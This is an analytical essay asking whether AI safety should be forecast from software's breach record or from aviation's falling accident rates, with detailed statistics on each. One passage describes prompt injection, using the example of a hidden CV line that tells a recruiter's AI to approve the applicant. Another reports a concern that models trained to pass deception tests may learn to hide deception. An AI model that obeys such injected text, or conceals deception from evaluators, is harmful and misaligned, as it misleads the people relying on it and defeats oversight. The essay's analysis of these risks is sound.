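# Should AI safety be forecast from the record of software or from the record of aircraft and other engineered systems?

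## The two forecasts and how they differ

Forecasters have little direct evidence about how much harm artificial intelligence (AI) will do. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, their makers replace the underlying models every few months, and the systems that worry people most do not exist yet. With so little evidence, forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases called the reference class, and then adjust for what is different about the present case. Life insurers, for example, group an applicant with people of similar age and health and count how many of those people died within a year.

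A forecast of AI safety can start from either of two reference classes. Commercial software kept producing breaches and failures as it spread, so the software base rate is the expectation that total harm from AI will grow as AI spreads too. The engineered-systems base rate is the expectation that accidents per use will fall steeply as design, investigation and regulation mature. It rests mostly on aviation, where airliners became far safer per flight as flying spread. Because there is so little direct evidence with which to adjust either starting point, the choice between them can determine the forecast.

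### Why the choice of class is hard

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. One case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data alone don't determine which class is right. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argued that every main account of probability has this problem, including those that do not define probability as a frequency. Roth and Tolbert (2025) retell a standard example in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. At a rodeo, 99% of the crowd got in without paying, but only 10% of the Boy Scouts and a third of the Canadians did. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99%, 10% or 33% depending on which group is used, and there are no other Canadian Boy Scouts to compare him with.

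AI is in Alfred's position because it is both software and an engineered product that people increasingly rely on for serious work, and no earlier generation of general-purpose AI has a full history to look up. Roth and Tolbert offer a partial solution. If two statistical models make very different predictions about many people, the outcomes for those people will show that at least one model is wrong. This method can't be applied directly to AI's path over the next decade, which is a single case. The practical hope is to break that path into many smaller forecasts, such as next year's rate of successful attacks on a given product, and see which class predicts them better.

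The two classes also overlap. Aircraft, reactors and medical devices all run on software, and Arkoudas points out in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code* that a separate regulator oversees it in each industry. So being made of code does not settle which record a technology will follow. That probably depends more on who checks the code, who attacks it, and who bears the losses when it fails.

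### The case for software

On those conditions, AI today looks a lot like commercial software. Companies update it constantly, so a test of last spring's version only partly covers this autumn's. It also has a huge attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker can get in. For an AI agent, a model that takes actions such as browsing the web or running code, the attack surface includes every text the agent reads. The security writer Bruce Schneier noted in October 2026 that AI systems are open to all the supply-chain attacks that work on regular software, meaning attacks through components from other suppliers. According to Evron's summary in *Are AI Agents Compromised By Design?*, Schneier and Barath Raghavan hold that agents use untrusted data and unverified tools in hostile settings, and that builders can make them any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three.

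David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre makes the most concrete version of the argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which compared two attacks in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. A job applicant might put an invisible line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it. Programmers can stop SQL injection at the root, because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, and David C thinks there's a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the flaw. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites. It declined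 after the industry adopted better defaults and is now rare. AI developers don't yet have equivalent defaults. Generative AI is now being built into most applications, and David C warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if developers do not design for the flaw.

Others base the forecast only on the spread of AI. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, expected the potential costs of accidents to keep growing as machine learning enters cars, power plants, hospitals and weapons. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, made the bluntest forecast, that AI failures will become steadily more frequent and more serious as AI becomes more capable. Their evidence is a timeline of 16 failures from 1959 to 2016, ten of them in the last two years, which they describe as an exponential trend. This is weak support because the list mixes events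 of very different severity, such as a robot killing a man and a Go program losing one game, and doesn't show how much AI people were using in each year.

Software vendors have mostly been able to avoid liability for failures, leaving their customers to bear the cost. Governments also have no tradition of tracking the harms of software as they track those of drugs or aircraft, according to *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) by McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. McGregor also writes that the situation is changing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand other suits waiting on the result.

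### The case for aircraft

People who expect AI to follow aviation predict that it will become safer over time. They can grant that AI is unreliable now, because early aircraft were too. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument in a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He said that airliners became safe through decades of fine tuning and careful engineering, and that AI is in the same situation. On this view, fearing that a superintelligent system will escape as soon as someone switches it on is like imagining in 1960 that engineers would put a thousand people aboard the first transatlantic jet without testing it. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him saying that mistakes along the way may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but will not wipe out humanity. TIME's editors added a note to the interview saying that thousands of passengers died in the trial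 and error that made today's airliners safe.

In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins, an aviation professor, describes how the industry brought its accident rate down. At first it learned from crashes. For example, manufacturers fitted warning systems after pilots forgot to lower the landing gear and crashed. Later, airlines, unions and government agencies pooled their data, so that analysts could spot a risky runway approach from ordinary flights before anyone crashed there. Staff could also report problems anonymously and without punishment. Higgins thinks today's AI companies resemble the early aviation firms, each working on safety alone and mostly reacting after something goes wrong. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly argues that investigators need to be independent of both the companies and the regulators, because otherwise companies tend to suppress incident reports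 or regulators politicise them.

There is also an economic argument. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that companies in many industries, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation, once competed by cutting corners on safety. The companies could do this because other people bore the cost, and the practice ended once regulation made them bear it themselves. If the same happens with AI, weak liability is temporary.

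All of this depends on institutions that AI mostly lacks. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those four industries, governments commonly set the acceptable level of risk, developers must show that they meet it, and outside inspectors check. AI companies mainly govern themselves. McGregor hoped in 2018 that companies would share their incident data as airlines do. Eight years later they largely do not, partly because plaintiffs' lawyers could use a frank record of harm against them. Tougher liability could therefore give companies a reason to prevent harm, but also discourage them from recording failures that everyone else could learn from.

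Learning from failures, as aviation does, also requires that people can see them. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not notice a flat spare until it is needed. The engineer worries that developers who train a model to pass tests for deception may also be training it to conceal deception better, which would turn evident failures into hidden ones. If that happens often enough, the recorded accident rate could fall while the real one does not.

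### Positions between and outside the two

Several people who know both records refuse to pick one. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, gives two reasons why AI safety is harder than aviation safety. The first is that aviation took about fifty years to cut its fatality rate roughly a hundredfold, and AI will not have that long. The second is that an airline can track one outcome, whether the plane landed safely, while a general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can. Barak also draws a lesson from computer security, that no single insight will solve the problem and developers need several layers of defence.

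Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to follow the record of transport and others that of social media. They stress that the two differ in how easily harm can be attributed. When a fault causes a car crash, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still dispute what harms social media causes. Kapoor and Narayanan are also more hopeful than most about software's own record. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they recall that internet worms once did billions of dollars of damage, and that defenders responded with better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who report flaws. They concede that the transition was neither smooth nor painless.

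Matthew Barnett, in *Against most AI risk analogies*, distrusts arguing about AI risk by analogy and asks people to hold the analogies they like to the same standard as the ones they don't. The comparison with ordinary software has an obvious weakness, which Barnett illustrates with a remark by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that people wrote the code that determines how Google Maps looks, but nobody produces a modern AI system that way. The comparison with aviation is weak because AI faces adaptive adversaries, people or systems that change their method when a defence appears, while hazards to aircraft such as weather and metal fatigue don't adapt.

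*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says AI developers should build their safety cases (structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptably low) on the methods of aerospace, nuclear and chemical engineering. Someone could agree and still expect AI's record to look like software's, because AI developers could adopt those industries' methods without matching their results.

### Count, rate and severity

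Part of the dispute is a confusion about what people are forecasting. The harm count is the number of harmful events in a period. Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as flights, miles, conversations or agent tasks. The harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure. It follows that:

harm count = exposure × harm rate

"AI harm will grow" is usually a statement about the count. "AI will get safer, as flying did" is usually about the rate. To see how the two relate, suppose that the rate falls as experience accumulates. This is a learning curve, and a common model of it is a power law with an exponent b: when exposure grows k-fold, the rate falls to k^(−b) of its old value. Multiplying the two changes gives the change in the count:

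k × k^(−b) = k^(1−b)

As use grows, the count rises if b is below 1 and falls if b is above 1. At exactly 1 it stays constant, because the improvement in the rate cancels the growth in use. Each doubling of use cuts the rate by 29% if b = 0.5, by 50% if b = 1, and by 65% if b = 1.5.

Take an invented example. AI agents carry out a million tasks in a year and cause 100 harmful events. Use then grows tenfold.

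| | Tasks | Harmful events per million tasks | Harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 million | 100 | 100 |
| After, b = 0.5 | 10 million | 32 | 316 |
| After, b = 1 | 10 million | 10 | 100 |
| After, b = 1.5 | 10 million | 3.2 | 32 |

With b = 0.5, harmful events can triple while each task becomes about two-thirds less likely to cause harm. McGregor writes that AI products are "broadly getting safer", without giving a figure, and Arnold and Toner expected the costs of accidents to keep growing. They could both be right, because for any b between 0 and 1 the number of accidents grows while each use gets safer. The software and aviation forecasts conflict over the number of accidents only if one side expects b to stay below 1 and the other expects it to go above 1.

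A few of the formula's assumptions look shaky for AI. It treats b as constant, but the history of SQL injection suggests a long bad stretch followed by a sharp improvement. It counts all units of use equally, but an agent working unsupervised for a day has many more chances to do damage than a chatbot answering one question. Growth in use matters too, because learning depends on all the experience so far, while the yearly count depends on this year's use. The formula holds when use grows at a steady percentage, because experience and yearly use then rise in step. Once use levels off, experience keeps accumulating, and the yearly count falls for any b above zero. A rapidly spreading technology therefore needs much faster learning than a mature one to keep its yearly harm from rising.

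Neither the count nor the rate of incidents measures their severity. The MIRI engineer's old industry scores every risk on probability and consequence separately, because a frequent scald and a rare explosion call for different treatment. Total harm is the count multiplied by the average severity, so one enormous incident can raise the total even when the count falls. A hundred incidents costing $10,000 each add up to $1 million. If there are only ten incidents but one costs $1 billion, the total is about a thousand times larger.

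LeCun disagrees most sharply with Yampolskiy and Spellchecker about how severe failures could be. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker consider failures of narrow AI moderately severe, like those in cybersecurity, but they think a single failure of a superintelligent system could be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery. LeCun's forecast of gradual refinement requires early failures to be survivable, so that engineers can investigate them and learn from them.

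## Commercial jets: how accident rates fell

Most of the evidence for the engineered-systems base rate comes from jet airliners. People have counted both crashes and flights since the late 1950s, so the accident rate is easy to calculate. Explaining why the rate fell is much harder, and a forecaster needs to know that before applying the record to AI.

### The record

Commercial flying was dangerous at first. In 1929 airlines had 51 fatal crashes, roughly one for every million miles flown. The first jetliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, and within two years metal fatigue had broken up two Comets in the air. The standard jet statistics exclude the Comet crashes because they start in 1958 or 1959.

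Even so, the early jets in those statistics look dangerous by today's standards. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives rates of hull loss, meaning accidents that destroyed the aircraft or left it not worth repairing. Retired jet types such as the Boeing 707 had about three fatal hull losses per million departures, compared with 0.04 for the current Airbus A320neo family.

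Boeing mainly compares 2006–2015 with 2016–2025. Between those decades, the rate of fatal accidents fell by 60% while departures rose by 22%. These figures imply that the number of fatal accidents fell by about half (0.40 × 1.22 ≈ 0.49), as Boeing reports, so the harm count fell as well as the harm rate. The longer record shows a bigger change. Boeing's regional figures imply about 285 million departures in the latest decade, with 31 fatal accidents. The roughly 713 million earlier departures had 614 fatal accidents, nearly eight times as many per departure.

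Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT measured a passenger's chance of dying per boarding. According to MIT News' *Study*, it was one in 350,000 in 1968–1977, one in 1.3 million in 1988–1997, one in 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk halved about every decade, falling by around 7% a year. These figures include deliberate attacks, which Boeing leaves out. They also average over countries with very different risks. In 2018–2022, passengers in the least safe of three groups of countries died 36.5 times as often per boarding as those in the safest.

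The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, counts turboprops as well as jets. Its five-year rate improved from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. In IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), the five-year average for all accidents, including less serious ones, fell from 1.97 per million flights in 2016 to 1.26 in 2021, but then stayed about level, at 1.27 in 2025. Inflation may be hiding some progress, because one of IATA's criteria for an accident is a repair bill above $1 million, a threshold it has not raised since 2005.

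### The missing Air India crash

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad and killed 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. It was the deadliest airline accident of the year, but it is not in Boeing's table of 2025 accidents. An international study group sorts accidents into categories, and Boeing leaves out any event that the group still lists as "unknown or undetermined", as it did this one when Boeing published in April 2026. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* omits the crash for much the same reason. IATA counts it, and so does the Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026), from a non-profit body that keeps a public accident database. The totals for the year are very far apart:

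| | Aircraft covered | Fatal accidents, 2025 | Deaths on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Jets over 27 tonnes, except Soviet, Russian and Chinese makes | 3 | 67 |
| IATA | Jets and turboprops of at least 5.7 tonnes | 8 | 394 |
| Flight Safety Foundation | Airliners for more than 14 passengers | 12 | 420 |

Boeing's rule makes some sense, because the industry uses these categories to decide which kinds of accident to work on, and a crash with no known cause doesn't help with that. But it has odd results. Boeing's table currently gives the 787 a lifetime hull-loss rate of zero, and a 2016 EgyptAir crash was added to the statistics only recently, after the study group moved it from "unknown" to "fire".

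Including Air India 171 would add 22% to Boeing's count of 1,115 deaths on board for the decade, but would raise the number of fatal accidents only from 31 to 32. The downward trend in fatal accidents is therefore reliable, but any claim about deaths in a particular year should be checked against the definitions used.

### Why more flying is not the explanation

Over Boeing's two decades, the fatal accident rate fell to 0.40 of its old value as exposure grew 1.22-fold. In the learning-curve formula from the previous section, that gives 1.22^(−b) = 0.40, so b = ln 2.5 / ln 1.22 ≈ 4.6. If experience alone explained the drop, each doubling of flying would cut the fatal accident rate by 96%.

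That calculation undercounts experience because it leaves out the flights before 2006. Total departures since 1959 grew by about 40% between the end of 2015 and the end of 2025. Using that growth instead gives b ≈ 2.7, or a cut of 85% per doubling, which is still implausibly steep. In the original learning curve, which the engineer Theodore Wright described in 1936 from aircraft factories, each doubling of output cut the labour per plane by about 20%.

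So added flight volume can't account for the fall. Most of it must have come from other changes during those years, such as those in aircraft designs, training, and the institutions that find faults and get them fixed. Regional differences support this. Over the last five years, African airlines had 9.37 accidents per million flights and North Asian airlines had 0.18, according to IATA, although both could buy the same aircraft and read the same accident reports.

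For AI, it is more sensible to borrow aviation's improvement per year than this b. Borrowing b would be a mistake because, if AI use grew tenfold and b were 4.6, the harm rate would fall about 40,000-fold, which nobody should expect. Aviation's fatal accident rate fell by about 9% a year across these two decades while departures grew by only about 2% a year, so the number of fatal accidents fell. At the same pace of improvement, a technology whose use grows by more than about 10% a year will have more accidents every year.

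Aviation seems to have gone through a phase like this. Airbus counts 1.8 million jet flights in 1965 and 8.3 million in 1975. The worst year on record for airline deaths was 1972, although the accident rate had been falling for a decade.

### Safer designs and compulsory fixes

Airbus sorts jets into four generations and gives a ten-year average accident rate for each. For the first two generations, the figure is the last average from before the time when only a few of those jets were still flying.

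| Generation | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| First, from 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 |
| Second, from 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttle | 1.11 |
| Third, from 1980 | Screens, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| Fourth, from 1988 | Fly-by-wire | 0.04 |

The best evidence that design made jets safer is that new devices reduced the particular accidents they were meant to prevent. The rate of crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground fell by 87% between the second generation of jets and the third, which introduced terrain warnings. The rate of accidents from loss of control in flight fell by 91% between the third generation and the fourth, which has fly-by-wire controls. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers pass the pilot's commands to the wings and tail, and can block a command that would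 make the aircraft stall.

The table probably overstates the effect of design. First-generation jets mostly flew in the 1960s and 1970s, when training and air traffic control were worse too. Comparing the third and fourth generations over the same ten years is fairer, but it doesn't account for the different work older jets do. Two of the three fatal accidents in Boeing's 2025 table involved cargo aircraft more than thirty years old. Airbus also has a commercial interest here, since its aircraft make 79% of fourth-generation flights. It places the Boeing 737-600 to -900 in the third generation and the older A320 family in the fourth, yet Boeing's figures show similar rates for the two, at 0.08 and 0.07 fatal hull losses per million departures.

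Regulators influence aircraft design through certification. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) outlines the American system, in which a manufacturer needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and further rules govern the manufacture and maintenance of each aircraft. For large airliners, the central requirement is that any failure that would destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which by convention means a probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers have to calculate this probability because no test programme could measure it.

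The calculation multiplies failure probabilities. Suppose a hydraulic system fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If an aircraft has two such systems and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, because 10^(−5) × 10^(−5) = 10^(−10). But if a single burst pipe or software fault can disable both systems, they are not independent, and the true rate may be thousands of times higher. Designers trying to meet the target therefore duplicate critical parts and look for anything the duplicates have in common.

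It's hard to measure how much certification contributed, because there is no fleet of uncertified airliners to compare against. Polinsky and Shavell cite a US government review that credits FAA measures with part of the fall in accidents among small private aircraft. That is reasonable support, but nobody could observe how many accidents would have happened without those measures.

Regulators can also order changes after an aircraft enters service. An airworthiness directive requires every owner of an aircraft type to inspect or modify it, often by a deadline, so one crash can lead to repairs on thousands of other aircraft. The evidence that directives prevent accidents is again mostly reasoning about how they work, plus many individual cases, because nobody has run a controlled trial that exempted some aircraft.

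In the 1970s, airlines also began training crews to share work and to speak up when a captain makes a mistake, and this was standard practice by the 1980s. Airbus credits this training with some of the fall in accident rates. It spread around the same time as third-generation jets arrived, so accident rates alone can't separate their effects.

### Investigation and near misses

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aircraft accident. It is separate from the FAA, so it can blame the FAA for an accident. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, an international agreement, requires other countries to investigate accidents too, and investigators should normally publish a final report within a year. The investigations are meant to prevent future accidents, not to assign liability.

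In a rough comparison of regions, the share of accident reports a region completes doesn't predict its airlines' safety very well. IATA found that African states had completed 19% of the reports due on accidents from 2019 to 2023, and African airlines have the highest accident rate of any region. But the former Soviet states in the Commonwealth of Independent States completed the most, 81%, and their airlines have the second-highest rate. North Asia, with the lowest accident rate, completed 67%. This is only weak evidence against the value of investigation, because airlines can learn from a good report whichever country wrote it.

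Many accident investigations have not produced a final report. IATA says that 63% of investigations worldwide were completed for those years. The Flight Safety Foundation found final reports for about 58% of airline accidents from 2020 to 2024, but for only 41% of the fatal ones. In Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026), IATA's head of safety puts the share at about half and sees no real progress. The foundation's president says that some agencies lack skilled staff, and that others hold back reports because they suspect someone brought the aircraft down on purpose. China has still not published a final report on a China Eastern crash from 2022. As of November 2026, nobody had set a date for the final report on Air India 171. Because of Boeing's rule about unknown causes, a slow investigation can also keep a crash out of the statistics.

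Near misses are far more common than crashes, so they can reveal a hazard earlier. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of them from American pilots and controllers. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. It has NASA collect the reports because people are more willing to admit mistakes to an agency that can't punish them. Higgins credits this kind of reporting, together with pooled flight data, with much of the later improvement. That is plausible, but nobody can count the crashes that reports prevented, and the evidence comes mainly from practitioners describing hazards they caught in time.

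### Liability, insurance and customers

An airline or manufacturer that expects to pay for a crash has a reason to prevent one. Treaties set what airlines owe passengers on international flights. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 presumed the airline was at fault but capped its liability at about $8,300 per passenger. The Montreal Convention of 1999 removed the cap. Airlines now owe proven losses up to roughly $200,000 per passenger whether or not they were negligent, and owe the rest unless they can show they were not. They must also carry insurance.

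The timing gives little support to the idea that passengers' legal claims made flying safe. Boeing describes dramatic safety improvement in the first decade of the jet age, when the low Warsaw cap still limited what airlines could owe for a passenger's death on many international flights.

Most of the direct evidence on manufacturers' liability comes from small private aircraft. Polinsky and Shavell review two studies of the period when American courts made manufacturers much easier to sue. The industry's liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Fatal accident rates, which had been falling for decades, fell more slowly after the change.

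Liability may even have made flying less safe. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, argue that it made new aircraft so expensive that sales fell by 90%. Owners kept flying their old aircraft, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000.

A law passed in 1994 freed makers of small aircraft from product liability claims once an aircraft was 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used that age limit to see how owners and pilots responded. The end of makers' liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident. As Tabarrok explains in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), manufacturers had built these aircraft long before and no longer controlled them, so any change had to come from the people flying them. Apparently people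 flew more carefully when they could no longer expect compensation from the maker.

These results don't transfer easily to airliners, because passengers can't make a flight safer by being more careful. They are also disputed. The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky strongly criticised the 2010 article, and the two economists, Polinsky and Shavell, defended it in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2015). Other reviewers pointed out that safety regulation was changing in the same years, which makes the simple before-and-after comparisons only suggestive.

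Polinsky and Shavell also limit their argument to products like aircraft, where regulators and customers already push hard for safety. They think liability adds little there, but expect it to do more for products without those pressures and for harm to people who never bought the product. AI has much weaker regulation than aviation and can harm people who never used it, so by their argument liability may improve safety more for AI than it did for aircraft.

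Insurance further weakens the financial penalty, since it covers most of an airline's direct costs from an accident (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988, *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*). Insurers could restore the incentive by charging careless airlines more, but the studies here do not measure whether premiums improved safety.

Airlines lose few customers after a crash, though this might be the penalty that matters most to them because they can't insure against it. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that crashes reduced demand little or not at all before the US deregulated its airlines in 1978, and they found only weak signs of a loss afterwards. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, puts their estimate at 10–15% of one month's traffic. In Taiwan, an airline lost about 22% of its monthly demand for around two and a half months after a crash.

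Investors didn't punish airlines much for accidents either. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, report that share value fell by an average of $4.5 million after an accident. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, find large price swings after crashes, but conclude that these reflect short-term trading and give airlines no direct motive to improve safety.

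Savage argues convincingly that crashes are too rare for passengers to tell which ordinary airline is safer, so an airline that spends more on safety can't charge more for it. An airline in financial trouble may even be tempted to cut maintenance, because that saves money now and any crash will probably come years later. Passengers do avoid a few carriers with notorious records, and sometimes particular aircraft models.

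The best evidence on the other side is Chalk's *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (1987). It found that manufacturers lost an average of $21.3 million in market value after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, and that lawsuits and regulation did not explain all of the loss.

Taken together, this work makes it unlikely that lawsuits or lost customers produced most of the gains. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies stopped cutting corners once regulation made them bear the cost. The evidence better supports their claim that regulation mattered than their claim that it worked by making companies bear the cost. Savage notes that similar airlines in the same region usually have no statistically detectable difference in their safety records. Common rules would produce that pattern, but so would passengers' inability to see differences in safety between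 airlines.

### Where the system failed

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had all of these protections and still crashed twice within five months. Boeing had added flight-control software that could push the nose down repeatedly based on a reading from a single sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing's employees. In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. The FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond, but let the fleet keep flying. In March 2019 a faulty reading triggered the software on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

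Airlines had flown the MAX roughly half a million times by then, so its rate was about four fatal crashes per million flights, worse than that of the long-retired early jets. The rate has since fallen because the MAX has made many more, safer flights, but Boeing's table still puts it at 0.27 fatal hull losses per million departures, more than three times the rate of the previous 737 models. So a new version can be far more dangerous than the one it replaces, even in an industry with a very good safety record. AI companies release new versions far more often, which gives them many more chances to make this kind of mistake.

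The collision over Washington on 29 January 2025 followed a failure to act on warnings. An airliner approaching Reagan National Airport hit an Army helicopter, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The safety expert Anthony Brickhouse told Fortune (2025) that American airports had seen several close calls in the previous two to three years. He said that if nobody makes changes when such a trend appears, "that near-miss becomes a mid-air collision". The Flight Safety Foundation likewise blamed a failure to act on warnings in time, along with weak oversight and poor airspace design.

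The NTSB finished its investigation and made 50 recommendations, but it cannot enforce them. In September 2026 it called 11 of the FAA's 33 replies "unacceptable" (Ryan 2026, *NTSB*). The main dispute is over equipment that shows pilots nearby traffic and sounds an alert. NTSB simulations indicated that the equipment could have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The FAA has not said whether it will require the equipment.

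## Commercial software: why failures and breaches persisted

Software has no equivalent of Boeing's accident table. Nobody counts how often people use programs, and no agency investigates every serious failure. A forecaster has to piece the record together from several data series that measure different things.

### The record

The best-known series is a count of vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to break into a program or misuse it. Most published flaws get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck thinks that AI tools caused most of the surge and that attackers have exploited about 1.4% of the flaws.

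The count of published flaws is closer to a count of the cracks that inspectors find in aircraft wings than to a count of crashes. Microsoft published about 100 advisories a month before June 2026 and 1,415 in October, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. At the time of release, attackers had exploited one of those 1,415. Finding more flaws can make software safer if vendors fix them and users install the fixes. The count also depends on who is allowed to file. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which is why the scoreboard does not report exploited flaws as a share of published ones.

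Counts of exploited flaws are a closer measure of harm, but sources differ on how fast they are growing. Researchers at Cisco Talos found that additions to the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws rose 37% in a year, while published flaws rose 105%. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's claim that exploitations grew by almost 100%. VulnCheck's steady 1.4% fits Google's figure better, because if the share of published flaws that are exploited stays constant while published flaws double, exploited flaws also double.

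The government catalogue misses some attacks. In November 2026 VulnCheck put decoy copies of OpenEMR, a free medical records program, on the internet. Attackers were exploiting five newly published flaws within 24 hours, but none of OpenEMR's flaws appeared in the catalogue (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*).

Financial losses are also easy to misread. In 2025, people reported $20.9 billion in online crime losses to the FBI, up 26% in a year, but fraud made up 85% of the total (Help Net Security, *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark*, 2026). Investment fraud was the largest category, at $8.6 billion (Matishak, *FBI*). In most of these crimes, the software works as its makers intended and the criminal deceives the victim. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, depends more on weak software. It accounted for only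 $32 million of the reported losses, although the FBI warns that many victims leave out downtime and repairs (Security Point Break, 2026).

The most useful long series on harm to organisations is the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency sponsored. It draws on a database of more than 150,000 publicly known incidents. Between 2008 and 2024, incidents rose from about 450 to about 3,000 a quarter, and the median loss rose from $190,000 to $2.9 million, after adjusting for inflation.

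Vulnerability and crime figures leave out failures that involve no attacker, which can be very large. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and led airlines to cancel thousands of flights.

### Why new flaws keep appearing

A program that nobody changes does get safer, but slowly. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter followed the operating system OpenBSD through fifteen versions over seven and a half years. They found strong evidence that people reported fewer flaws in the original code over time. The median flaw in that code still survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began.

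Vendors usually add features to a program every few weeks or months, and new code brings new flaws. Google estimated in 2024 that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. So a vendor can learn steadily from its mistakes and still ship as many flaws as before, because the code it has learned about is a shrinking part of the product. An airliner's design, by contrast, changes little over decades of flying, and the regulator has to approve the changes.

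Better tools can make new code safer. Google began writing new parts of Android, its phone operating system, in programming languages that prevent common memory errors. Those errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, even though most of the old code remained. The decline of SQL injection also came from changing how developers write programs.

Developers also build most programs largely from components that other people wrote. This saves work, and one repair to a component can protect everyone who uses it, but one flaw can expose them all. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that records what a program is doing. Thousands of products contained Log4j, often buried inside another component, so many companies couldn't tell whether they were using it. A US government review board expected vulnerable copies to remain in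 use for a decade or longer. Airliner designers, by contrast, try to avoid sharing parts between backup systems.

Meanwhile, companies have exposed more of their systems to attack by connecting them to the internet so that customers, suppliers and staff can reach them. Among incidents in the Cyentia Institute's data where the method of intrusion is known, the share that came through internet-facing applications rose from single digits to as much as 38% within a decade.

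The security engineer Ross Anderson showed in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) why testing struggles to keep up with a large attack surface. In his example, a product has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours will find about one bug. A defender who tests for ten million hours, 10,000 times as long, will find about 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total. So there is a 99% chance that the defender has missed the bug the attacker found.

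In the example, there are a huge number of bugs and no efficient way to search for them, and AI may be changing both. Talos expects the 2026 surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. If that is right, the surge is partly a one-off clearing of old flaws. That would leave fewer flaws in old programs, but it wouldn't stop vendors from adding new ones.

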